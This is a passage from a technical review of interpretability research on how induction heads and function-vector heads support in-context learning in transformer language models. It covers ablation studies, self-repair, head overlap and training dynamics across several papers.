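Disabling the five heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. The top figure, for GPT-Neo, isn't reliable, because disabling 32 random heads from outside the group destroyed nearly as much (63.5%). In GPT-2 Small, disabling five random heads in the same layers typically destroyed only 0.5%.

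In GPT-2 Medium, removing the five heads that were best at predicting repeated tokens raised the average loss on those tokens from 0.20 to 0.62 nats. This is roughly equivalent to the typical probability of the right token falling from 82% to 54%. The five heads are about 1.3% of the model's 384. In Llama-3-8B, removing a slightly smaller share, 1%, eliminated most of the model's accuracy above guessing on the repetition task.

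Differences between the two tests may explain this. A long exact repeat is easy to predict, and any one of several heads may be enough to identify the next token. Choosing between "Foo" and "Bar" can depend on a small difference between two logits, so a modest loss of signal can change the answer.

Five is also an arbitrary number, and larger models may have many more induction heads that the ablation didn't disable. But the results for GPT-2 Small suggest that missed induction heads are not the full explanation. Its group of 30 contains the five induction heads, a previous-token head and 24 others. Disabling the previous-token head alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and disabling the 24 others alone destroyed 13.5%. Disabling all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, far more than the sum, so when only one part was disabled, the other must have compensated for it.

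### How other components compensate

Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. They first noticed it in sentences like "After Ana and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where a model should predict "Ana". In GPT-2 Small, three heads called name movers are mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output. When researchers disable them, the model often still predicts the right name.

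*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two kinds of later heads that make up for the loss:

- **Backup heads** also copy names. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes them attend less to the right name. Without the name movers, they attend to it more and raise its logit.
- **Negative heads** lower the logit of the name they attend to. The name movers' output makes them attend more to the right name, so without it they attend less and lower the logit less.

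The negative heads don't contribute anything new to the right answer. They only stop opposing it, but the effect on the logit is similar.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that self-repair after the removal of single heads occurs across the whole range of text used in training, not just in this type of sentence. It appeared in many later layers of several models, though the amount varied a good deal from head to head.

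Whether components change what they do after an ablation is still under debate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of them don't. Instead of removing a signal all at once, they turned it down in steps and measured the contribution *E* of a later component to the model's answer. Over the normal range of the signal, the results fit a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

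Here λ is the strength of the signal (1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone), "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which always opposes the signal.

In an invented example, a head adds 2.0 to the margin of the right answer. A later counterweight always contributes 0.2 (own) and contributes a further −0.5 (γ) when the head is present. The intact model's margin is therefore 2.0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.7. Removing the head leaves only the counterweight's 0.2, so the margin falls by 1.5, although the head was adding 2.0. The counterweight follows the same rule in both cases, even though its change from −0.3 to 0.2 can look like compensation for the missing head.

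Ahmad and colleagues tested this mainly on true-or-false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. They chose the components for their links to words like "true" and "false", so these proportions may not be typical. For the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the line, and all seven were counterweights.

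Their tests of the straight line don't involve induction heads or few-shot prompts, so it isn't clear to what extent compensation hides the effect of ablating induction heads. But because compensation is possible, a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the disabled heads were unimportant.

Self-repair may also affect which heads survive pruning. The gradient score that Bansal and colleagues used for OPT-66B reflects every route from a head's output to the loss, including routes through later components that counteract the head. If those components cancel most of a head's contribution, the head gets a low score and is pruned early, even if its direct contribution to the correct answer is large.

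### Other mechanisms

Ablation also can't show that induction heads are the only thing that matters. To solve the repetition task, for example, a model has to recognize that J E J E repeats a pair of letters and work out which label goes with repetition. Different heads might do these two jobs. Disabling either set could reduce accuracy to 50%, so a fall to 50% doesn't mean the disabled heads were doing the whole task.

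Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge this, and note that disabling only one part of a model cannot rule out other mechanisms. They also did not check whether any of their induction heads carry a function vector as well. To test for a second mechanism, researchers would need to disable the heads thought to be responsible for it, then disable the induction heads again, except any that belong to both groups.

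## Function-vector heads

The best-known candidate for a second mechanism is a group of heads whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, many prompts made of pairs of opposites and averaged the residual stream at the last token in layer 12. When they added this average to the stream while the model processed a single new word, with no examples, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contained something like "give the opposite", so they looked for the heads responsible.

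### Finding the heads

They scored each head separately:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples and a query that the model answers correctly. Average the head's output at the last token.
2. Make 25 prompts in which the examples' answers are in random order, so that "hot" might come with "small". Record the probability that the model gives to the right answer for the query.
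3. Run the shuffled prompts again, but replace this one head's output at the last token with the average from step 1.
4. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
5. Average the rise over the shuffled prompts, and then over all tasks.

For a head *h*, a task *t* and a shuffled prompt *p* with the right answer *y*, the effect is

effect(*h*, *p*) = P(*y* after replacing *a*ₕ with *ā*ₕ,ₜ) − P(*y*)

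where *a*ₕ is the head's output on the shuffled prompt and *ā*ₕ,ₜ is its average output on correct prompts. The head's score is the average over tasks:

FV(*h*) = (1/*N*) Σₜ (average of effect(*h*, *p*) over the shuffled prompts for task *t*)

Here *N* is the number of tasks, which was 18 for GPT-J. Todd and colleagues call this the average indirect effect, but "function-vector score" is more descriptive.

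In an invented example, a head's output has only two numbers. On three correct antonym prompts it is (0.9, 0.2), (1.1, 0.0) and (1.0, 0.4), so the average is (1.0, 0.2). On a shuffled prompt ending in "clean", the head's output is (0.1, 0.3) and the model gives "dirty" a probability of 4%. Replacing (0.1, 0.3) with (1.0, 0.2) raises that probability to 9%, an effect of 0.05. On a second shuffled prompt, ending in "tall", replacing the head's output with the same average raises the probability of "short" from 10% to 13%, an effect of 0.03. The head's average effect for antonyms is therefore 0.04. If its average effect is 0.06 for capital cities and 0.02 for plurals, its score is the mean over the three tasks, 0.04.

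That would be among the best scores in a real model. The highest was about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Meta's Llama 2 70B. Even the top head, inserted alone, raises the probability of the right answer by only a few percentage points.

A low function-vector score doesn't mean that a head is unimportant for in-context learning, because the averaging in step 1 limits what the score can detect. The antonym prompts have different queries and answers, so the average keeps what a head's outputs have in common and weakens anything specific to one answer. A head that only copied the right answer out of each prompt would therefore score low, however useful it was. Todd and colleagues also scored heads only on abstractive tasks, most of which leave no answer in the prompt to copy.

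### Adding up the heads

The function vector for a task is the sum of the top heads' average outputs:

*v*ₜ = Σ *ā*ₕ,ₜ, over the heads *h* in the top group

The heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ by task, so each task has its own vector. If the invented head above had one partner whose average output on the antonym task was (0.3, −0.5), the antonym vector would be (1.3, −0.3).

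Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads because the benefit of adding more leveled off around there for most tasks. They scaled this number roughly in proportion to the total for larger models, using 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. The figure of about 2% is a rule of thumb carried over from GPT-J, not a measurement of how many heads the mechanism uses in the larger model.

They then added each vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model (layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

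| | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures cover only queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten examples, so ordinary few-shot prompting would score 100% on them. If Llama 2 70B had answered 80% of all queries correctly, 83.8% of those would be about 67% of the total. In GPT-J, at least, including the queries that the model had answered incorrectly made little difference to the vectors' effect.

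The result without examples is more impressive because the model has only the query and the vector. A shuffled prompt still shows the model what kind of word to answer with, and Llama 2 70B got more than half of those queries right without the vector.

With function vectors, Llama 2 70B reached 74.2% accuracy on 34 further tasks without examples. Many of these tasks were extractive, a type not used to choose the heads. In GPT-J, however, the vectors helped little with synonyms, sentiment or matching athletes to their sports.

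The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means', it gave the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. With the French vector, it defined "daily" as "tous les jours".

### A parallel discovery

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently reached a similar result in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave a model some examples followed by an unrelated query, such as "Plum", and copied the entire residual stream at the final arrow from a middle layer as their "task vector". They then ran the model on the real query without the examples and replaced its residual stream at the arrow with the task vector.

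Across 18 tasks and models of up to 30 billion parameters, inserting the vector in place of examples preserved about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy, while the models reached only 10–20% with neither. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed verbs in the past tense but the researchers inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, its answers matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

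This method doesn't identify the heads responsible, because the residual stream contains the output of all earlier layers. Selecting heads also seems to produce a cleaner signal. When Todd and colleagues added the average of the whole stream to GPT-J, accuracy without examples rose to only 9.5%, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. Hendel and colleagues got much better results from the whole stream, perhaps because they replaced the stream instead of adding to it and searched for the best layer.

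### Carrying a task and carrying it out

These experiments show that a few heads carry enough information to identify a task, but other parts of the model still have to perform it. Function vectors have almost no effect when added in the last layers (in Llama 2 70B, the effect drops sharply after layer 48). If they raised the right answer's logit directly, they should work at least as well close to the output.

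Antonyms show more formally that later layers must combine the function vector with the query in some more complicated way than addition. If performing the task only meant adding a fixed vector *v* to a word's vector, then big + *v* = small and small + *v* = big, so 2*v* = 0 and "big" and "small" would have the same vector.

The vector also contains more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues converted the antonym vector into a probability for every token, then built a substitute that matched those probabilities for the top 100 tokens. In GPT-J, without examples, the substitute achieved 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. A substitute that matched the whole vocabulary reached 39.6%, so the token probabilities account for part of the effect.

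Function vectors can sometimes be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. Adding the vectors for "copy the last item of a list" and "give the capital of the first country", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", made Llama 2 70B give the capital of the last country 94% of the time, compared with 81% when the model was given ten examples. The same method worked only 17% of the time for translating the last word into French, compared with 84% with examples.

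In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) reports similar evidence from six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors worked best when added in layers 2 to 8, though the right answer became readable from the residual stream only around layers 28 to 32. They also worked best on tasks that a model could already do fairly well without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), which suggests that the vectors redirect existing abilities. Nadaf built the vectors from the whole residual stream, so these results don't test the selected heads directly. Nadaf also cites a study of 36 models in which the reliability of function vectors varied substantially between model families.

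When Llama 2 70B reached 83.8%, all 5,120 heads and every feed-forward network were still running, and the vector was an extra signal. These results therefore do not show that a model could do without its other heads. They also do not show that the 100 selected heads are necessary, which would take an ablation to test.

### What the heads attend to

At the end of a few-shot prompt, the top ten function-vector heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the examples' outputs, such as "cold" in the pair "hot, cold". An induction head would do the same, because the prompt ends in "A:" and each example's output follows an earlier "A:". Attention on few-shot prompts is therefore not enough to tell function-vector heads from induction heads.

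Testing heads on repeated random tokens can distinguish induction heads from other heads that behave similarly on few-shot prompts. Three of the ten function-vector heads had high prefix-matching scores on this test (0.56, 0.49 and 0.31). The other seven did not, though several of them had attended to the outputs in the same way on few-shot prompts. Some heads with high prefix-matching scores also had low function-vector scores. Todd and colleagues conclude that induction heads help form function vectors, along with other kinds of heads, but ten heads in one model are a small sample.

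Function-vector heads also favor some examples over others in a way that prefix matching can't explain. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which some examples were ambiguous. The pair "let, let" could illustrate the past tense or copying, while "make, made" fits only the past tense. When three of the ten examples were unambiguous, the function-vector heads in Google's Gemma 2 2B gave those three 61% of their attention to the examples. Prefix matching wouldn't favor those three, because every output follows the same separator.

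When the researchers blocked the examples from attending to one another, the share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that an even split would give. So most of this preference depends on earlier layers comparing the examples first. Wang and colleagues also isolated the function vector that each example would produce alone. A weighted sum of these vectors came close to the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles). *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had proposed much the same idea as a conjecture.

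### Function vectors and concept vectors

If a function vector encoded "give the opposite" in the abstract, it should look the same whether the prompt is in English or French, and whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, using Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. They wrote prompts for seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms, and cause and effect, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 in all.

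They found function-vector heads with the usual score, averaged over all three formats. To find heads that encode a concept regardless of format, they measured the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts. The head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a table with a 1 for each pair that shares a concept and a 0 for each pair that doesn't. The score is high if the head's outputs are more alike for prompts that share a concept than for prompts that don't. The sum of the top heads' outputs is a *concept vector*.

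Function vectors depended heavily on prompt format. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. Within one type of format, the vectors in Llama 3.1 70B had an average similarity of 0.90, even across concepts. The figure for concept vectors was 0.55, so they retain some information about format, but much less.

The two methods also chose different heads, with none in common among the top five in any model. Opiełka and colleagues describe the groups as largely distinct. Further down the rankings, however, they share more heads than chance predicts:

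| Model | Shared heads in the two top 100s | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13 | 2 |

Both kinds of head are concentrated in similar layers, which may account for some of this.

To see what the vectors do, the researchers gave the models prompts with three examples of one concept followed by two translations into French. In one prompt, the concept was antonyms and the query was "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favored the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The next table shows which tokens gained the most, in percentage points, after the researchers added an antonym vector built from five heads.

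| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French prompts | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), the beginnings of French words | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice prompts | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

This is only one query, but the general pattern was similar. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

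Concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task that is already present but not to introduce one. The heads they come from also never ranked among the top five when Opiełka and colleagues inserted average outputs from one format into shuffled prompts of another. Models seem to represent concepts in a fairly abstract form, but the heads that do so most clearly are not the ones that drive few-shot performance. The researchers suggest that these heads might act as a backup, and a test that changes one head at a time could miss that role.

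The same experiment offers only weak evidence that function-vector heads drive performance in every format. Inserting the best head's output raised the right answer's probability by 12 to 41 points in open-ended prompts, but by only 1 or 2 points in multiple-choice prompts.

The ranking also varies by format. When the researchers ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 70B separately for each format, only three heads were in the top ten for all three formats, and six were in the top ten only for multiple-choice prompts. A list of function-vector heads based on open-ended word tasks, like the one for Llama 2 70B, could therefore miss heads that matter for multiple-choice questions. Most of the tasks that Bansal and colleagues used to prune OPT-66B are multiple-choice.

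## Induction heads and function-vector heads compared

Removing induction heads can lower few-shot accuracy, but the argument for a small core also needs premise 3, that the loss of induction itself causes the damage. Yin and Steinhardt (ICML 2025) tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They scored every head for both induction and function-vector behavior, then removed heads of one kind while keeping those that scored highest for the other.

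### How far the two groups overlap

They calculated each head's average prefix-matching score over 1,000 sequences, each made of 50 random tokens followed by an exact copy. They used Todd and colleagues' score for function vectors. They treated the top 2% of a model's heads on each score as its induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively.

In seven of the 12 models, no induction heads were also function-vector heads. In the other five, between 5% and 15% of the induction heads were.

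In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20, so a 5% overlap is one head and a 15% overlap is three. If the two scores were unrelated, the groups would share 0.4 heads on average and none about two-thirds of the time, so finding no overlap would be unsurprising. Two or three shared heads are more than expected by chance.

The two kinds of head are more clearly connected in the full rankings. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 51st to 102nd place, well above a typical head but outside the top 20. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two kinds are distinct but correlated. Part of the correlation may come from location, since induction heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads are only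 slightly deeper.

### Ablation with exclusion

Because of this correlation, an ordinary ablation of induction heads also removes heads that help carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt addressed this with ablation with exclusion. To remove *n* induction heads, they took the *n* heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, skipping any in the top 2% by function-vector score. To remove function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% by prefix-matching score.

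In an invented model with 100 heads, the top 2% is two heads. Suppose the prefix-matching ranking begins A, B, C, D and the function-vector ranking begins F, B, G, C. Removing three heads of each kind gives:

| | Without exclusion | With exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads removed | A, B, C | A, C, D |
| Function-vector heads removed | F, B, G | F, G, C |

Exclusion keeps B out of both groups of removed heads because B is in the top two on both scores. C ranks third on one score and fourth on the other, so it isn't excluded and ends up in both groups.

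The researchers mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads and measured ten-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. They had used 26 other tasks to identify the function-vector heads. About 70% of the 45 tasks are abstractive, such as translation and naming a country's capital.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads did more damage still. The gap between induction and function-vector heads narrowed as more heads were removed, because the larger set of top-ranked induction heads included more function-vector heads. For example, a function-vector head ranked 80th for prefix matching stays in the model when the top 5% of 1,024 heads are removed, but not when the top 10% are.

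When the top function-vector heads were left in place, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when the top induction heads were left in place. The two kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

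This is the best evidence against premise 3. If few-shot learning depended mainly on matching and copying, models that lost many of their best matching heads should have done much worse than models that lost random ones. The result also held when the researchers used zero ablation or replaced a head's output with another head's.

### What exclusion leaves open

The top-2% cutoff affects the two halves of the experiment differently. Removing 20% of the heads by prefix-matching score will also remove many with moderately high function-vector scores, which makes it even more striking that the damage was no worse than random. But the function-vector heads that were removed can also include good induction heads, such as C in the example, so some of the damage attributed to function vectors could come from lost induction.

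Exclusion also can't show which activity matters in a head that does both. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the damage from ordinary induction-head ablation to such heads, but each one could be helping through matching and copying on some tasks and through a function vector on others.

The finding that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy also follows partly from how the two scores are defined. A function-vector score measures a head's effect on answers in few-shot prompts, though for tasks other than those used to test accuracy, while a prefix-matching score measures only attention. Ranking induction heads by their causal effect on copying, as Feucht and colleagues did for token induction heads, would make the comparison fairer.

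Finally, removing a group of heads can have little effect because large opposing effects within the group cancel out. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models prompts with four labeled pairs of numbers and a fifth pair to label. The labels followed a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is more than 7, otherwise B". Among the heads sensitive to the examples' labels, some supported the correct answer ("writers") and others suppressed it ("cancellers").

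In Pythia-410M, removing the writer heads for one family of rules lowered the correct label's log-probability margin over the wrong label by 0.25 nats. Removing the canceller heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. Across three models and two families of rules, removing the cancellers improved accuracy in every case, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The models were not very good at these tasks (Pythia-410M scored 54.6% on a two-way choice), and Wang selected the heads by a different method from Yin and Steinhardt's. But induction heads could cancel one another in the same way, so some of them may affect the output even if removing the whole group is "no worse than random".

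### The opposite result for token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the exclusion experiment on 10,000 texts using token-loss difference, the measure Olsson and colleagues used to argue for induction heads. In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of head mattered more than random heads. Above 345 million, removing induction heads reduced the measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap shrank as models grew. Function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, so which kind of head matters more in these larger models depends on the measure.

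A more recent experiment suggests why. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained a conventional 3-billion-parameter model and two unusual ones. They applied ablation with exclusion to 9% of the heads and measured the extra loss at each position in a text. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly constant. Removing induction heads raised the loss less at first, but the increase grew with position.

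A constant increase in loss largely cancels when one subtracts the loss at token 500 from the loss at token 50. Suppose that removing function-vector heads adds 0.30 nats at token 50 and 0.32 at token 500, while removing induction heads adds 0.05 and 0.15. The token-loss difference falls by only 0.02 in the first case and by 0.10 in the second, even though removing function-vector heads raises the loss more at both positions.

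The conventional model followed this pattern. Its function-vector heads remained more important than its induction heads for predicting late tokens, but its token-loss difference depended more on the induction heads. A large effect on token-loss difference therefore shows only that a head becomes more important as the text gets longer, not that it is especially important for predicting late tokens.

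### How the heads change during training

Yin and Steinhardt used published snapshots from throughout training to follow individual heads in seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their average score rose sharply, then leveled off or fell slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training.

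Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high prefix-matching scores, comparable to those of the dedicated induction heads. Their prefix-matching scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that made the opposite transition.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong, so the mature function-vector mechanism probably didn't produce that early improvement. Induction heads may therefore matter for few-shot learning early in training, even if a finished model doesn't need most of them. The timing is approximate because the study used eight snapshots of each model.

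Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about the connection.

One view is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A model first learns the simpler induction mechanism, then converts some of its induction heads to a more effective one. This would explain why induction heads turn into function-vector heads but not the reverse, why function-vector heads appear later and in deeper layers, and why the remaining induction heads have so little effect on few-shot accuracy. It doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high prefix-matching score.

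**The second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with another function.** A head that seems to change from an induction head into a function-vector head may instead be adding a second function. Its prefix-matching score would fall because its attention is divided among more kinds of token, which would explain the correlation between the two scores. But if the combination mattered, function-vector heads without much induction should be less important, yet removing them still hurt accuracy a good deal. Yin and Steinhardt consider this a significant challenge to the conjecture. The challenge is weaker than it looks, because a head counts as lacking induction if its induction score is outside the top 2%, and it could still be at the 95th percentile.

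To test the first conjecture, they proposed suppressing induction during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop. Şahin and colleagues did something close to this when they trained one of the models described in the first section with much less reward for copying. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point. In the other model, only one did, and it got there gradually. Function-vector heads still developed in that model and remained causally important for abstractive tasks.

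Learning from fewer tokens does not fully explain the second model's result. When Şahin and colleagues excluded the same number of tokens at random, the model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the normal model. When they excluded the tokens that copying could predict, accuracy was 13.3%.

So function-vector heads can develop without many strong induction heads. A weaker version of the conjecture is still possible, because prefix matching didn't disappear. But of the ten heads that were best at prefix matching in the copy-suppressed model, six made the correct repeated token less likely, compared with two in the normal model. If function-vector heads did develop from these heads, they built on where the heads attended rather than on copying.

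Kapl and colleagues' results add weak evidence about where induction heads and function-vector heads come from. One of their models started with four layers and grew by repeatedly duplicating its middle layers, so most of its final heads descend from a few early ones. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descend from two heads in one layer of the original model, and half of its 12 strongest function-vector heads descend from two different heads in the next layer. At least in this model, the two groups came mostly from different original heads, though the function-vector heads or their ancestors could still have done prefix matching at an earlier stage.

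### The case for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova found that disabling 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B eliminated most of its accuracy above guessing on a letter-pattern task. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's results, but the two papers use quite different tasks. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the right label always appears among the examples and the inputs often have a strict form. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that the prompt doesn't contain, so copying should matter less in them.

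Yin and Steinhardt instead suggest that earlier ablations had an effect because some of the ablated induction heads also act like function-vector heads. This is plausible, but they didn't rerun the pattern tasks with those heads excluded from the ablation. Their overlap figures also make this explanation harder to believe for a small ablation. The top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B is about ten heads. If at most 15% of them were also top function-vector heads, one or two heads would have to account for most of the damage.

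Heads with somewhat lower function-vector scores could also contribute, as could heads that the standard score misses. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested a model on off-by-one addition, in which every sum is one too high. Given 16 examples, the model scored 86%. With six heads ablated, it returned to ordinary addition, scoring 0% on the off-by-one version and 100% on the usual one. These six heads carry the "+1" step, and none of them is in the standard set of function-vector heads. Pruning that spares the top function-vector heads may therefore still remove heads that carry a task.

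Crosbie and Shutova's knockout test is more specific than an ablation, but it can't distinguish copying a label from collecting information about the task. Putting a different token before each example's answer might separate the two better. A head that relies on exact prefix matching would then have nothing to match, while a head that locates answers by their role might still find them.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, also found evidence in favor of induction heads. In models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing matched random heads. These models have only 12 to 24 heads per layer, so 2% is less than one head. If the researchers rounded up to one, they removed between 4% and 8% of all heads. They didn't spare function-vector heads, so the result agrees with Yin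 and Steinhardt's ordinary ablations and doesn't contradict the ones that spared those heads.

Sabry and Belz also mixed short copying exercises into the training text of some models. These models developed stronger induction activity but didn't get consistently better at few-shot tasks. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple function tasks. Removing induction heads did the most relative damage to models trained only on natural text, so a model with more or stronger induction heads doesn't necessarily depend on them more. Sabry and Belz suggest that the copying exercises produced more redundant induction heads, so losing a few mattered less.

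### Grown and looped models

How much a model depends on induction heads also varies with how it gets its depth. Besides the conventional 3-billion-parameter model and the one grown by duplicating layers, Kapl and colleagues trained a looped model, which runs the same block of eight layers twice in each pass. All three models process each token through 36 layers in total and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

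The researchers used Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion method and 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples each. In every model, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, and removing induction heads reduced token-loss difference more. This difference therefore also holds in models whose architecture and training data differ from those of the original 12.

But removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the conventional model, even though the top 2% of function-vector heads stayed in place. In these two models, induction heads also eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting tokens late in a text.

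One possible reason is that duplicating or reusing a layer also multiplies its induction heads. Strong heads in the grown model reappear every four layers, which is the size of the duplicated block. After training, the grown model had higher prefix-matching scores than the conventional model but lower function-vector scores. It still scored about 7 points higher on the math problems in GSM8K when given eight solved examples.

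Each kind of model was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the result. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that removing induction heads is generally almost harmless in transformers above 1 billion parameters.

### Heads that work together

A task may need both induction heads and function-vector heads. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, removing function-vector heads hurt word translation about as clearly as removing concept induction heads did. Transferring the outputs of function-vector heads from one translation prompt to another changed the language of the answer, while transferring those of concept induction heads changed its meaning. A model that loses either kind gets the translation wrong, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show what a head contributes.

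A function vector can also supply a rule but depend on later heads to apply it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this in Gemma 2 2B with sequences of the form A B A, where the model has to supply the last item. With no examples in the prompt, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With the vector still added, disabling nine later heads that read out the answer reduced accuracy to 13%.

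In the same experiment, disabling seven *symbolic* induction heads, which follow the pattern A B A whatever A and B are, lowered accuracy to 65%, so the function vector made up for most of their output. For the pattern A B B, disabling them made no difference. An earlier study, cited in the same paper, found a correlation of 0.82 between symbolic induction and function-vector heads. Whether induction heads and function-vector heads are separate groups therefore depends on how abstract a pattern can be and still count as induction.

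### Another explanation for the overlap in OPT-66B

The correlation between the two scores suggests a new explanation for the link between importance and prefix matching in OPT-66B. If function-vector heads matter for the 14 tasks used in the pruning, they will tend to survive it and raise the survivors' average prefix-matching score, because they match prefixes better than most heads do. Some function-vector heads may be former induction heads that retain a weaker form of their old attention pattern.

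The same explanation works in reverse, since induction heads have unusually high function-vector scores and may survive pruning because they contribute to a function vector. In either case, a common cause could produce the overlap even if induction itself doesn't help the model answer the questions.

Prefix matching can arise as a by-product. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The increase was small, but those heads were untrained, so some of a model's total prefix matching may not reflect anything useful learned in training.

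Function-vector heads alone would explain only a small part of the overlap in the earlier hypothetical example. In that example, 92 induction heads had an average score of 0.60, and 60% of the model's total prefix matching remained after 70% of the heads were pruned, twice what random pruning would leave. Suppose that OPT-66B also has 92 separate function-vector heads with an average score of 0.15. If all of them survived, instead of the 28 expected by chance, they would add about 6 percentage points to the 30% expected at random. If all the induction heads survived, they would add about 26. With these numbers, the common-cause explanation works only if it also explains why the induction heads survive.

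Some facts about OPT-66B don't fit this explanation well. In Yin and Steinhardt's models, function-vector heads are in slightly later layers than induction heads. In OPT-66B, the important heads are centered in somewhat earlier layers than the heads with high prefix-matching scores. If function-vector heads came later than induction heads in OPT-66B too, they would be farther from the center of the important heads than induction heads are. The zero-shot prefix-matching curve also stays high at first, although zero-shot prompts contain no demonstrations from which to build a function vector.

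Heads that are important with one or five examples have higher prefix-matching scores, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because both induction heads and function-vector heads should become more important when the prompt contains examples.

No published study appears to have computed function-vector scores for the heads that survive pruning, in OPT-66B or any other model. Related work measures other effects of pruning. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measures how removing whole heads changes attention. At 70% pruning, removing heads by the size of their weights reduced attention to the first token from 42% to 10%, and removing random heads reduced it to 15%. But these averages include the removed heads, whose attention becomes almost uniform once their weights are zero, so they are weak evidence about the surviving heads.

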